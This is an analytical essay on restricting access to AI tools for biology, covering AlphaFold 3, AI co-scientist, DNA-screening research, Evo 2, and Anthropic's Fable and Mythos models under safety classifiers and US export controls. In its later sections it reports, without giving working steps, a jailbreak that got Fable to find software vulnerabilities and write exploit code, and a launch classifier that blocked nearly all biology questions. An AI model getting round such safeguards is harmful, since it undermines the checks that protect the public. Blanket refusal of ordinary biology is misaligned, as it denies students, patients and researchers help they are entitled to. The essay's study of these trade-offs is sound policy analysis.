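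More than 1,000 scientists had signed by the end of May, according to GEN, a biotechnology magazine. Dunbrack told the magazine that he had warned the editors against publishing without code and never got to review the revised paper. Mohammed AlQuraishi, a computational biologist at Columbia University, wanted the weights as well. After AlphaFold 2 came out, outsiders had spent years working out when it succeeded and when it failed, and they could not do this through a website.

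*Nature*'s editor-in-chief, Magdalena Skipper, replied that the journal considers many factors when deciding whether authors must share code, including "the potential implications for biosecurity". In such cases it asks for alternatives such as pseudocode. In an editorial, the journal added that private companies now fund most research and usually do not publish it in peer-reviewed journals, so journals should work with them. AlQuraishi and Wankowicz answered that this created different standards for academics and companies.

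Both sides had a point. Other scientists can learn more from a paper with pseudocode than from a trade secret, and several groups later made good use of the pseudocode. But peer review is a weaker check if the reviewers cannot run the software.

### Commercial and biosecurity motives

DeepMind gave a commercial reason for not releasing the code, although Skipper's reply had suggested that safety might explain it. *Why AlphaFold 3 needs to be open source* (Johnson, 2024) quotes Pushmeet Kohli, then DeepMind's vice-president of research, as saying the company had to balance scientific access against "Isomorphic's ability to pursue commercial drug discovery". Johnson, a doctoral student who works on protein engineering, found no statement from DeepMind citing biosecurity as a reason for limiting access.

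Griffin, Howard and colleagues (2024) consulted more than 50 experts for the company's biosecurity assessment, *Our approach to biosecurity for AlphaFold 3*, published at the launch. They concluded that the company could release the model safely. They argued that AlphaFold 3 predicts the structure of molecules but does not design new ones, and that the Protein Data Bank, a public archive, already contains structures from viruses and other pathogens. In their view, the model did not materially increase the risk compared with other publicly available structure-prediction tools.

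This last claim could be true even though the company was also advertising AlphaFold 3 as far more accurate than its competitors. If an attacker's main difficulty is making a pathogen in a laboratory, more accurate predictions about its proteins may not help much. But DeepMind was assessing its own product, and outsiders without the code could not check its conclusion.

The server blocked a small number of viral proteins. Griffin and colleagues described this as a trial of screening methods for more powerful future models, and wanted to keep false positives low.

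The other restrictions fit the commercial motive much better. A ban on commercial use stops a rival drug company that respects contracts, but it would not deter a terrorist. The fixed list of small molecules might have hindered someone designing a poison as well as a medicine, but DeepMind gave up that control for academics six months later, when it let them run the model on their own computers.

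In 2023 DeepMind published the code for AlphaMissense, which predicts whether genetic mutations cause disease, but held back parts of the model, saying this was to prevent unsafe uses. Johnson argues that it should have done the same with AlphaFold 3 if it was worried about misuse.

Biosecurity may matter more for later models. In July 2026, Google DeepMind and Isomorphic Labs published a joint policy, *Our approach to bioresilience* (2026), which treats possible misuse of AI as one of several biological threats. Helen King, who is responsible for safety policy at Google DeepMind, said in Axios' *Google bets that AI can stop bioweapons* (2026) that the company would not launch a model that reached its critical capability level without suitable safeguards. She said no model had reached that level.

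### The release to academics

After more than 500 people had signed the letter, DeepMind and Isomorphic announced on X that they would release the model, including its weights, for academic use within six months. Johnson worried that a post on X was not binding. But the companies kept their promise, and on 11 November 2024 Isomorphic Labs announced the release of the code and weights in an update to *AlphaFold 3 predicts the structure and interactions of all of life's molecules*. Later that month, *Addendum* (Abramson, Adler and colleagues, 2024) added a code link to the record in *Nature*.

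The timing suggests that the protest worked, although DeepMind may already have been planning an academic release. The signatories had an unusually strong position because they could cite *Nature*'s written policy asking authors to share their code, whereas a hospital that wants earlier access to a medical agent has no comparable rule. DeepMind also wanted the journal's approval and the goodwill of the scientists who had made AlphaFold 2 famous.

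The release made AlphaFold 3 only partly open. According to Google DeepMind's *AlphaFold 3*, anyone can download the code for non-commercial use, but scientists must request the weights through a form. Applicants give an institutional email address and a website that confirms their organisation exists. Google grants access "at Google's sole discretion" and aims to answer within three working days. Only people working for non-commercial organisations qualify. They may share the weights only within their organisation, and nobody may use the model's predictions to train a similar model.

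Most of these terms protect a business, although they resemble vetted access. The unique identifier in each copy of the weights could also be useful for biosecurity, because if a copy appeared on a public website, Google could find out whose it was. That might make approved users more careful than a licence alone would, though it would not get the weights back.

The terms for AlphaFold 3 are still in force. *Same Seed, Different Top Prediction* (2026), a study of how the model runs on different kinds of chip, lists the terms for both the weights and the predictions as last modified on 9 November 2024, two years before they were consulted for the study. A drug company therefore still cannot use AlphaFold 3 without a separate deal.

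### The independent versions

Other groups tried to reproduce the model without waiting for Google to change its mind. They had the pseudocode, and the data DeepMind trained on were all public. They mostly lacked computing power and knowledge of the many small decisions that never appear in a paper.

A start-up called Chai Discovery produced Chai-1, the first publicly available replication of AlphaFold 3. Doctoral students and a researcher at MIT then built Boltz-1 in four months. Ouyang writes in *Democratizing science with Boltz-1* that they had to borrow processors from the US Department of Energy and the company Genesis Therapeutics. They described the model in a preprint on 20 November 2024, nine days after Google's academic release of AlphaFold 3. Their centre, the MIT Jameel Clinic, published the code, weights and training data under a licence that allows commercial use, and reported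 that Boltz-1 was as accurate as AlphaFold 3.

DeepMind and Isomorphic had the model to themselves for about six months, until they opened it to academics and the release of Boltz-1 gave other drug companies an alternative. By restricting AlphaFold 3, the two companies may have helped to create a competitor that they could not control. *Benchmarking open-source tools for in silico antiviral drug discovery* (2026), a review of software for finding antiviral drugs, credits the episode with spurring the development of Boltz-1. The students might have worked on something else if the companies had released AlphaFold 3 for every use in May 2024.

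AlQuraishi's group took longer, launching OpenFold3 with a large consortium in October 2025. Woody Sherman, who chairs the consortium's executive committee, explains in Science News' *The AI model OpenFold3 takes a crucial step in making protein predictions* that some technical settings were missing from both DeepMind's code and its paper, so differences between the two models remain. In March 2026 the OpenFold Consortium also published its training data and reported competitive results for most kinds of molecule.

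Hugging Face's *AlphaFold3-family model weights, converted to run in one package* now offers seven models, all under licences that permit commercial use. How they compare with AlphaFold 3 depends on the task. The antiviral review found that AlphaFold 3 still predicts structures better than the Boltz models, but Boltz-2 can also estimate how strongly a drug will bind. In *Beyond AlphaFold 3* (Ramon, Cheruku and colleagues, 2026), an open model, OpenDDE, performed best on 200 complexes of antibodies with their targets. A company that cannot use AlphaFold 3 in late 2026 therefore loses fairly little, and may get better results for antibodies with OpenDDE.

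A group of students with borrowed processors got round the restrictions on AlphaFold 3 within the year, so the restrictions would not have contained the model for long if it had been dangerous. A model trained on secret laboratory data would be harder to copy, and drug companies own a lot of such data. Only about 2 per cent of the public structures used for these models include a drug-like molecule. Five companies are now jointly training OpenFold3 on their private collections, using a method that keeps each company's data on its own machines.

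In February 2026 Isomorphic announced a stronger system, IsoDDE, in a 27-page technical report, but kept the model and its methods private. In Scientific American's *'An AlphaFold 4'—scientists marvel at DeepMind drug spin-off's exclusive new AI*, AlQuraishi calls IsoDDE a major advance but adds that "we know nothing of the details".

The protesters have much less influence over IsoDDE. They had written that AlphaFold 3's level of disclosure would suit an announcement on a company website, and Isomorphic presented IsoDDE in roughly that way. *Nature* had argued that journals should work with companies so that their research is peer reviewed, but Isomorphic announced IsoDDE without a journal article. This does not prove that the protest discouraged the company from publishing in journals, especially since it has drug-development deals that could be worth billions of pounds and its own good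 reasons for secrecy.

### How AI co-scientist works

Google's other restricted tool for biologists gave them ideas to test. A scientist describes a research goal to AI co-scientist, for example finding new drug targets for a liver disease, and a group of AI agents based on Google's Gemini model works on it. Google DeepMind's *Co-Scientist* (2026) describes their jobs:

- **Generation** reads the literature and proposes hypotheses.
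- **Proximity** groups similar hypotheses, so that the system does not keep exploring the same idea.
- **Reflection** criticises each hypothesis as a peer reviewer would, checking whether it is correct and new.
- **Ranking** compares hypotheses in pairs and stages debates between them.
- **Evolution** combines and improves the best ones.
- **Meta-review** looks for patterns in the debates and writes the final proposal for the scientist.

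A supervisor agent divides the work and can run several lines of enquiry at once. The improved hypotheses go back into the competition, so the cycle can continue as long as the scientist will pay for computing.

The ranking uses Elo scores, as chess does. If one hypothesis is *d* points ahead of another, its expected chance of winning their debate is 1 / (1 + 10^(−*d*/400)). With a lead of 200 points, this is about 76 per cent. A hypothesis gains more points for beating a higher-rated opponent than for beating a weaker one.

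The judge in these debates is also an AI model, so a high score means that the model rated a hypothesis as convincing. *Towards an AI co-scientist* (Gottweis, Weng and colleagues, 2025), the paper that presented the system, found that answers with higher scores were more often correct on a set of difficult science questions. This is encouraging, but those questions had known answers, and a new hypothesis still has to be tested by experiment.

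### The first results from partners

Google announced AI co-scientist in February 2025 with laboratory results from three areas.

The system searched for existing drugs and compounds that might work against acute myeloid leukaemia, an aggressive blood cancer. Specialists chose some of its suggestions for testing, and several inhibited leukaemia cells in the laboratory. One was KIRA6, an experimental compound that Google presented as a new candidate for this disease. These results are early, and many substances that kill cancer cells in a dish prove too toxic or ineffective in patients.

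**Liver fibrosis.** Gary Peltz's group at Stanford University asked the system for ways to treat liver scarring caused by chronic disease. It proposed three types of target that control how genes are switched on and off, and the group tested drugs against them in small clusters of human liver cells. *AI-Assisted Drug Re-Purposing for Human Liver Fibrosis* (Guan et al., 2025) reported that drugs for two of the three types reduced signs of scarring, while drugs for two targets that Peltz had picked himself did not.

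This is the most useful of the three designs because it compared the system with an expert, but the comparison was very small, with only two choices by one scientist. *New Scientist* also quoted Steven O'Reilly of the biotechnology company Alcyomics, who objected that the drugs were already well known to work against fibrosis.

**Antibiotic resistance.** José Penadés and Tiago Costa at Imperial College London gave the system a problem they had already solved in unpublished work. Certain pieces of DNA move between bacteria and can help spread resistance. These pieces build their own protein shells but need tails from viruses that infect bacteria to attach to a new host. A given tail usually fits only some bacteria, yet the same pieces of DNA turn up in very different species. The scientists had found that the DNA pieces use tails from several kinds of virus. The system ranked this explanation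 first within two days.

The story spread that an AI had reproduced years of secret work in 48 hours. *New Scientist* then reported that much of the answer had already been published. A 2023 paper by the same group had shown that these pieces of DNA take tails from viruses, and the scientists had included it in the material they gave the system. At the time of the paper, they thought this happened only inside a single infected cell, but they later discovered that the shells can also pick up loose tails outside it. Penadés told the magazine that everything had been published in separate pieces and that the system had put them together.

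This makes the result less impressive, but it still has value. Many good hypotheses combine known facts, and the experts had not found the missing step obvious at first. But the scientists chose the background paper and wrote the question after they knew the answer, which may have steered the system towards it. A better test would use questions from scientists who do not yet know the answer, and count how often the top suggestion holds up in an experiment.

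### From trusted testers to individual researchers

Google kept AI co-scientist in a tester programme for 15 months. By May 2026, researchers at more than 100 institutions had worked with it. *Gemini for Science*, by Kohli and Matias, describes Google's wider community of testers for scientific tools as ranging from doctoral students to Nobel laureates. The drug company Daiichi Sankyo, Bayer Crop Science and the American national laboratories were using a version for organisations in a private preview.

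On 19 May 2026 Google announced that it would open the system to individual researchers through an experimental tool called Hypothesis Generation. Researchers could register interest on a website, and Google would admit them gradually. A paper on the system appeared in *Nature* the same day.

Google had also commissioned independent tests of whether people could misuse the system for chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear purposes, citing the system's "demonstrated proficiency" in the life and physical sciences. After the tests, Google built safety classifiers that flag unethical research goals and reduce the chance that the system will reveal dangerous information.

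Google's announcement gives neither results from these tests nor a false-positive rate, so a microbiologist who registers cannot tell in advance whether the classifiers will block ordinary questions about infection. Still, Google gave much wider access than OpenAI, which a month earlier had reserved GPT-Rosalind for organisations that pass a review. The two companies may have judged the risks differently, or Google may have thought that a tool for generating hypotheses helps an attacker less than one for designing molecules.

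The testers' clearest contribution was laboratory work. Google can run thousands of debates between AI agents, but it needed Peltz's experiments on liver cells and Penadés's on bacteria to find out whether the winning ideas were true. Testers presumably also reported mistakes and inconvenient features. Google writes that they helped make the tool useful but gives no examples of changes it made because of them, so it is hard to say whether Google learned more from 100 institutions than it would have from ten.

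Some testers were also close collaborators. Google DeepMind names Peltz, Penadés and Costa among the project's key contributors. This is normal for joint research and gives them proper credit, but it means the best-known evaluations did not come from independent users.

The published successes probably overstate how useful the system is to an average scientist. Suppose 100 partners each tested one suggestion, and each suggestion had a 5 per cent chance of working. About five would succeed, and the chance of at least three successes would be 88 per cent. Google could then announce three impressive results even though about 19 out of 20 suggestions had failed. The real success rate may be far higher, but nobody can calculate it without knowing how many suggestions the partners tested.

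The choice of partners matters here much as it did in Google's clinical studies. Peltz has studied the liver for years and can discard a silly suggestion in a minute, while a new doctoral student might spend six months on it. But an expert may already know most of what the system finds in the literature, so a scientist moving into an unfamiliar field could benefit more. Google's wider release makes it possible to find out who benefits more, if somebody records the failures as well as the successes.

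It is also unclear whether the 15 months of restricted access prevented any harm. Google had few users to monitor and added its classifiers before the wider release, which is a sensible order. But if nobody with bad intentions would have used the tool in 2025, the restriction mainly delayed other scientists.

### Sensitive data in the hands of a third party

Microsoft faced a different problem with a study of DNA screening, because publishing its full methods might have helped people evade the checks. In *Strengthening nucleic acid biosecurity screening against generative protein design tools*, Wittmann, Alexanian and colleagues (2025) used openly available AI tools to redesign 72 harmful proteins, such as toxins, aiming to change each protein's sequence while keeping its predicted structure. They produced tens of thousands of variants and ran them through the software that DNA companies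 use to check orders.

Some of the software missed many of the variants. The team worked privately with its makers to improve it, and the tools then caught on average about 97 per cent of the variants most likely to keep their function. Nobody made the proteins, so the study does not show how many would have been harmful.

*Science* published the paper in October 2025 without the most sensitive data and code. Microsoft gave these to the International Biosecurity and Biosafety Initiative for Science (IBBIS), a non-profit based in Geneva. IBBIS sorts the material into tiers by how dangerous it could be. Scientists who want it explain who they are, where they work and what they plan to do. Biosecurity experts review the request, and successful applicants sign an agreement that includes a duty of confidentiality. The rules also provide for releasing material once the danger has passed, and for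 another organisation to take over if IBBIS closes.

This is a better arrangement than *Nature* made for AlphaFold 3. Scientists who doubt the results can ask IBBIS, which does not sell drugs or software. The paper also gave the reason for the restriction and a plan for ending it. IBBIS is not completely independent of Microsoft, which gave it an endowment to run the service, but an endowment paid at the start gives a donor less influence than a yearly grant it can cancel. The Biosecurity Data Levels proposed in 2026 would apply similar tiers to data for training AI.

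Restricting the data gives limited protection, because the design tools are public and a capable group could produce its own variants. It mostly denies people a shortcut, in particular the knowledge of which variants got past which software.

### Evo 2 and the missing viruses

The Arc Institute, a non-profit research organisation in California, developed Evo 2, a model of genomes, with Nvidia and several universities. *Genome modeling and design across all domains of life with Evo 2* (Brixi, Durrant and colleagues, 2025) describes training it on about 9 trillion letters of DNA from across the living world. The developers restricted what the model could learn by leaving out viruses that infect eukaryotes, including all human viruses, and then published the weights, the code and the training data.

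A plant breeder or cancer researcher can use Evo 2 without applying, belonging to an institution or paying a fee. Nobody has to guess at users' intentions or risk refusing a legitimate applicant. But the model works poorly for people who study human viruses, including those working on vaccines.

A virologist whom OpenAI or IBBIS turns down can send more evidence, but Evo 2's developers cannot grant her an exception, because the model never learned the capability she needs. She can train the model on the missing viruses herself, as some biosecurity researchers have already done, but so can anyone else with the data, the skill and enough computing power.

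## One model at two levels of restriction, and the government's part in access

Unlike the developers of Evo 2, Anthropic left risky biological knowledge in its most capable model and tried to control who could access it. On 9 June 2026 it released the model under two names. Anyone could use Claude Fable 5, but safety classifiers kept it from answering questions on certain topics. Approved users got Claude Mythos 5, the same underlying model with some of those safeguards lifted.

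In April, Anthropic gave an earlier version of the model, Claude Mythos Preview, only to the members of Project Glasswing. Axios pointed out in *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) that the company had thought at the time no existing safeguards were sufficient, and was selling a public version less than three months later.

Mythos also comes with some safeguards in place. Glasswing's members got it with the cybersecurity safeguards lifted. Biologists were to get it with the biology and chemistry safeguards lifted but the cybersecurity ones still on, so that a virologist admitted for her research would not also get a tool for breaking into computers.

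### How a request reaches the weaker model

Anthropic builds the biology classifier from a set of written rules, which it calls a constitution. The rules separate the topics Fable may discuss from those it may not. Staff use them to develop training data, train the classifier and check its behaviour. The classifier looks for restricted tasks in users' requests and harmful material in Fable's output. When it flags either, the system sends the request to a weaker model and tells the user. The weaker model was Opus 4.8 at launch and Opus 5 by August.

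If a student asks Fable how a vaccine works and triggers the classifier, a weaker model answers instead. Anthropic considers this far better than a refusal, and the student might not notice the difference if the question is easy.

The rules are hard to write because useful and dangerous biology overlap. Scientists have to grow a pathogen to make a live vaccine against it. The blood-pressure drug captopril came from work on the parts of a snake's venom that make a victim's blood pressure fall sharply. A drug company and a poisoner might use identical words to request help isolating those parts.

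Anthropic wants the classifier to block dual-use requests as well as clearly harmful ones. The classifier also blocks requests that are very likely harmless but close to the boundary, a band Anthropic calls a safety margin. A wider margin lets fewer harmful requests through but blocks more harmless ones.

The margin also gives some protection against jailbreaks, which are ways of wording a request so that it gets past the safeguards. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that, with the cybersecurity classifiers, a minor jailbreak may get a request just past the boundary but reach only the harmless material inside the margin. A universal jailbreak, which unlocks a whole class of harmful behaviour, would get past the margin as well.

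Classifiers that judge each exchange separately can miss someone who spreads a project over many innocent-looking questions. To look for such patterns, Anthropic at launch required business customers to let it keep all their Fable and Mythos traffic for 30 days. This was awkward for organisations with patient records or unpublished drug designs. In September Anthropic let eligible customers use Fable without retention while it prepared a system that stores the data in the customer's own cloud account.

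### A launch with almost all biology blocked

Earlier Claude models blocked only a narrow set of questions about biological weapons. Anthropic said this might no longer be enough, because well-resourced groups might want help with very risky research and the models had become better at real scientific work. Mythos 5 had beaten specialised protein models at Dyno Therapeutics' virus-shell task. That skill is useful for gene therapy, but it could also help someone design a dangerous virus.

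Anthropic therefore launched Fable with almost all biology questions blocked, knowing this would annoy people with harmless ones. Complaints began at once, and The News International's *Why Anthropic’s Mythos-class Claude Fable 5 refuses to answer basic biology questions* (2026) appeared the next day. Toohey (2026), in *Anthropic's most powerful model comes with a kill switch aimed at you*, described the fallback as a downgrade switch pointed at the user. pharmaphorum's *Anthropic puts life sciences at heart of new AI model* reported a backlash from AI researchers. The company had made the reaction worse by using the same announcement to promote the model's abilities in drug design and biological hypothesis generation and to say that most biology questions would be sent elsewhere.

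At launch, Anthropic said that the safeguards triggered in fewer than 5 per cent of sessions on average. That average covers all users and topics, most of which have nothing to do with biology. If 2 in every 100 sessions concerned biology and all of them triggered a fallback, the overall rate could still be below 5 per cent, even though the biologists would never get an answer from Fable.

On 7 August Anthropic announced a new classifier. The company had rewritten the classifier's rules to describe harmless uses in more detail, asked internal and external experts for comments, and retrained it. In Anthropic's tests, biology-related fallbacks fell by about 85 per cent. Fable would now help users interpret laboratory results, understand symptoms and learn biology, and would give health professionals more help with clinical tasks. These are the questions patients, students and doctors ask most,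 so the change was an improvement for them.

### What the 85 per cent leaves out

Fewer fallbacks could mean that the classifier has become more accurate or merely more lenient. Suppose that people ask 1,000 biology questions, 10 of them harmful, and that the old classifier sends all 1,000 to the weaker model while the new one sends only 150. Fallbacks drop by 85 per cent whether those 150 include all 10 harmful questions or only 5. In the first case the new classifier is much better, but in the second it lets half the harmful questions through.

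Anthropic says it checked that the new classifier "would still generally trigger" for harmful and dual-use research, but its announcement does not give the share of such requests that the classifier misses. Publishing that figure would probably not help an attacker much, as long as the company did not publish the examples that got through.

Which questions the figure covers is also unclear. In August Anthropic applied it to all biology-related fallbacks across its products. In September it described the same change much more narrowly, as 85 per cent fewer interventions on harmless requests about elementary biology and medicine. Under the September description, a school that asks mostly elementary questions might see nearly all its fallbacks disappear, while a toxicology laboratory might see no change.

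The percentage also does not show how many fallbacks remain. If almost every biology question triggered a fallback in June, roughly one in seven still would, or about seven a day for someone who asks 50.

### Earlier release for everyone else

Anthropic defends its very broad classifier on the grounds that it allowed an earlier release. People could use the model for programming, finance or physics while the company refined the classifier. Anthropic says that waiting for a more precise one would have delayed access for everyone by weeks or months.

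The dates support this. The better classifier arrived 59 days after the launch, so waiting for it would have delayed other users' access by about two months. They lost almost three weeks of that access anyway when the government intervened. The wait might have been even longer, because Anthropic planned to use the traffic it retained to find false positives. Biologists were no worse off than before the launch, because the weaker model that answered their questions was the company's next most capable one.

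Critics argue that biologists bore most of the burden of a release that benefited other people, including Anthropic, which could start charging for the model. Anthropic also had more options than releasing Fable with only a crude filter or holding it back, because it could have opened vetted access for biologists on the same day. At launch it promised that some biomedical researchers and companies could join "in the coming weeks", but it did not announce the first participants until late August, 11 weeks later. The company was busy with the government for part of that time, which may explain some of the delay.

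I find Anthropic's argument persuasive for a short restriction, but it gets weaker with every month the restriction lasts, and a filter that is still there after a year is in practice a permanent part of the product.

The company now faces commercial pressure to loosen its filters. In Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards*, Joseph Perla, who founded a company that routes requests between AI models, says his users wanted to rely less on Claude partly because of the interventions. A company quickly notices when customers leave over false positives, but it may never learn of a harmful request that its filters missed. This is a good reason for someone outside the company to measure both kinds of error.

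### What professional biologists went without

The August revision changed little for research biologists. *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Constantin, 2026) listed virology and toxicology among the work that Anthropic still barred, and the company's own list also included molecular design. Anthropic conceded that Fable "isn't yet usable for professional biology research and drug development".

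How much these scientists lose depends on how much better Fable is than the model that replaces it. On Terminal-Bench-Science, which tests AI agents on scientific work, Fable 5 scored 24.7 per cent and Opus 5 scored 29.0 per cent. The difference is within the margin of error, so a biologist sent to Opus 5 in August may have lost very little. In September Fable 5.1 scored 52.6 per cent, with Opus 5 completing any biology tasks that the classifier flagged. Physicists then had a much stronger model than biologists, at least until Opus 5.5 came out later that month. These scores are for scientific work in general, so they are only a rough guide to the loss in biology.

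Many medicines work by binding to a target in the body, so finding a molecule that binds is an early step in making one. Anthropic had Mythos 5.1 design proteins to bind to 12 targets, and two outside organisations tested the designs in the laboratory. Nearly 50 per cent bound, compared with the 10 to 15 per cent that Anthropic describes as typical. At those rates, a laboratory that wanted ten working binders would have to make and test about 20 designs with Mythos, or between 67 and 100 without it. The comparison is approximate, because some targets are much easier than others. Laboratory tests are expensive, so needing fewer of them would matter most to small groups, which also have the most trouble getting vetted.

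Anthropic's plan for admitted biologists has become more cautious. In June the company intended to give them the model with the biology and chemistry safeguards removed. By September it was giving them the model with safeguards designed for professional research, which still blocked some requests.

The 5.2 models, released on 9 November, keep the same division. Anthropic announced a price cut of a fifth for both in *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026). The more important change for scientists is that organisations can now apply for Mythos through the Life Sciences Verification Program, which was open only by invitation in early September.

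### An executive order about hacking

Anthropic does not choose Mythos users alone. On 2 June, a week before the launch, President Trump signed the executive order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*. It gave agencies 60 days to develop a classified test of how well AI models can carry out cyberattacks and related tasks. The director of the US National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models".

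The order also directed the agencies to design a voluntary framework under which a developer can give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners. The developer and the government can also choose together which partners get the model early.

According to Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, an earlier draft had allowed the government 90 days. The White House cancelled a signing ceremony after calls from David Sacks, its former AI adviser, and other technology leaders, and Trump signed a version with a shorter period 12 days later. One worry was that a voluntary review could become a licensing system, and the final order rules out using it to create a mandatory licence. Lawfare also notes that the order gives the testing to security agencies, whereas a civilian standards office had previously run the government's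 evaluations. This makes it harder for outsiders to learn how a model was judged.

The order does not mention biology, so it would not cover a model that was highly capable in virology but poor at hacking. It mentions rural hospitals only as operators of critical infrastructure whose computers need protection. Under the order, a hospital might therefore get early access to a model that finds vulnerabilities in its software, but not to one that helps its doctors or scientists.

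### Nineteen days without Fable

The government then imposed compulsory export controls on Fable 5 and Mythos 5, in a Commerce Department letter that Anthropic received on Friday 12 June. According to the law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), Anthropic now needed a licence before any foreign person could use either model. The requirement also covered foreigners inside the United States, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. The company had no reliable way to check users' nationality immediately, so it switched both models off for everyone.

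The trouble had started when Amazon researchers found a way to make Fable identify software vulnerabilities despite its safeguards. In one case, Fable also produced code showing how to exploit a vulnerability. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) called the method a narrow jailbreak and objected to the recall of a product used by hundreds of millions of people. The company later reported that every model it tested, including its own small Claude Haiku 4.5, could produce the same demonstration.

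The administration disagreed. In Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*, a senior official blamed the company's "recklessness" in responding to the problem and its unwillingness to address the government's concerns. *U.S. Imposes Export Controls on Anthropic's 'Mythos' Over Concerns of Misuse* (Kim, 2026) reports that the letter, which Reuters had obtained, warned that military intelligence officials in countries such as China and Russia might exploit the models. If Anthropic's tests are right, this jailbreak gave such officials nothing new, but the government could still have reasonably worried about what the next one might give them.

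On 26 June the Commerce Department exempted "certain trusted partners" from the rule for Mythos, and Anthropic restored the model to a set of American organisations that run or defend critical infrastructure. The department lifted the controls on both models on 30 June. Fable returned the next day after a 19-day absence, with a new classifier that blocked the Amazon method more than 99 per cent of the time. The classifier also flagged more harmless programming requests than the old one.

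A hospital or laboratory that had built its work around Fable lost access to it within hours because of a dispute about software flaws, not biology. Anthropic's other models stayed available, so the sensible precaution for anyone who depends on such a system is to test a second model in advance.

Anthropic, Amazon, Microsoft and Google have since begun to draft a common scale for rating jailbreaks. It would score how much a jailbreak adds to what an attacker can do with existing tools, how many kinds of attack it works for, how much effort it takes to use and how easily others could find it. The Amazon method would presumably have scored low on the first measure. The scale could help a government decide when to act, though the companies would be writing the standard by which others judge their products.

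### Whether the system amounts to licensing

The Commerce Department's use of its powers surprised lawyers. According to Mayer Brown, the department had not previously treated an AI model itself, as distinct from its weights or code, as a controlled technology. It also treated use over the internet as an export, although it had published advice in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote access to software was not an export. Congress was still considering a bill to give the department that authority. A customer with employees in Canada sued to overturn the directive. S&P Global (2026) reported that Jeffrey Kessler, head of the department's export-control bureau, told Congress that other agencies had not formally reviewed the decision and were not legally required to.

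On the day of the Mythos exemption, OpenAI announced that, at the government's request, it would first release its GPT-5.6 models to a small group of partners. It called the limit a short-term step. OpenAI said it had told the government about the partners' participation, but Stratfor's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026) described the partners as vetted by the government.

The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) concluded that the order had created a licensing system in all but name. A second Lawfare article, *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026), took a similar view in October. The argument is that, whatever the order's wording, a developer that has seen the government shut down a rival's product will think carefully before declining a nominally voluntary review.

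The administration could answer that it withdrew its controls on one company's models in less than three weeks. Mayer Brown also grants that the administration's fear of foreign military intelligence had a factual basis. This is a fair defence of acting once in an apparent emergency, but it does not explain the secrecy that followed. Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* reports that the administration finished the framework in early August but declined to publish it. According to The Information, the administration was still refusing to release information about the framework in November. Companies can hardly prepare for a standard they are not allowed to read, and scientists waiting for a model cannot tell whether the developer or the government is delaying it.

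### The government's influence on who gets in

In biology, the government influences access through the Life Sciences Verification Program. Anthropic worked with the government to develop the programme and enrol its first participants. In September only American organisations had access to Mythos 5.1, and Anthropic was coordinating with the government to admit others in the United States and abroad.

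The announcements do not explain what the government does in this partnership. It might advise on the rules, check names against intelligence files or approve each applicant. A rejected applicant can try to persuade Anthropic to reconsider if the company made the decision, but if an agency made it on secret evidence, Anthropic may not be able to tell her why.

Involving a government has several advantages. It knows more than a company about who is trying to build weapons. Anthropic cites an American intelligence assessment that several states probably maintain offensive biological or chemical weapons programmes, and such a state could give its agents convincing false credentials. The American government already assesses people who work with dangerous pathogens. It also doesn't earn money from subscriptions, and voters can remove it. Anthropic believes the government should be able to block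 unsafe releases if it does so through a transparent and fair process set out in law.

The June directive did not meet that standard. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* noted that the government had not made it public. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* reported criticism that the system was arbitrary and acted only after the fact, and suspicion that the administration was punishing Anthropic for insisting on limits to military use of its models. Whether or not the suspicion is correct, outsiders cannot tell an honest decision from a vindictive one when officials publish neither their rules nor their reasons.

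Nationality is also a poor test for access to AI for biology. Export controls are designed to keep technology from foreign countries, so they divide people by citizenship. Under the June rule, an American laboratory could not have let an Indian postdoctoral researcher use Fable, but the rule would not have stopped a malicious American with a university email address. Most proposals for vetting biologists would instead assess a person's project and who oversees it, which are more closely related to the danger.

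Starting with American organisations could be a serious drawback in an outbreak. The first scientists to study a new virus may well work in Africa or Asia, and the public model would send their questions to a weaker model. Anthropic supports foreign science in other ways, including free credits for partners around the world, but credits for the public models do not help with the virology that those models block.

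Limiting access to American institutions is easier to defend as a first phase. American officials can check an American institution more easily than a foreign one, and a small pilot should reveal mistakes before the programme grows. Foreign hospitals and institutes would have less reason to complain if Anthropic and the government said when the phase would end and what foreign applicants would need to show. The health ministry or biosafety authority in the applicant's country could do part of the checking.

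On balance I would rather have a public authority involved than leave these decisions to a company that profits from them, but only if the authority works openly. The proposed Pathogen Data Board is a better model than the June letter because it would have written rules, a deadline for each decision and an independent body to hear appeals. The criteria can be public even if the intelligence behind a particular refusal stays secret.
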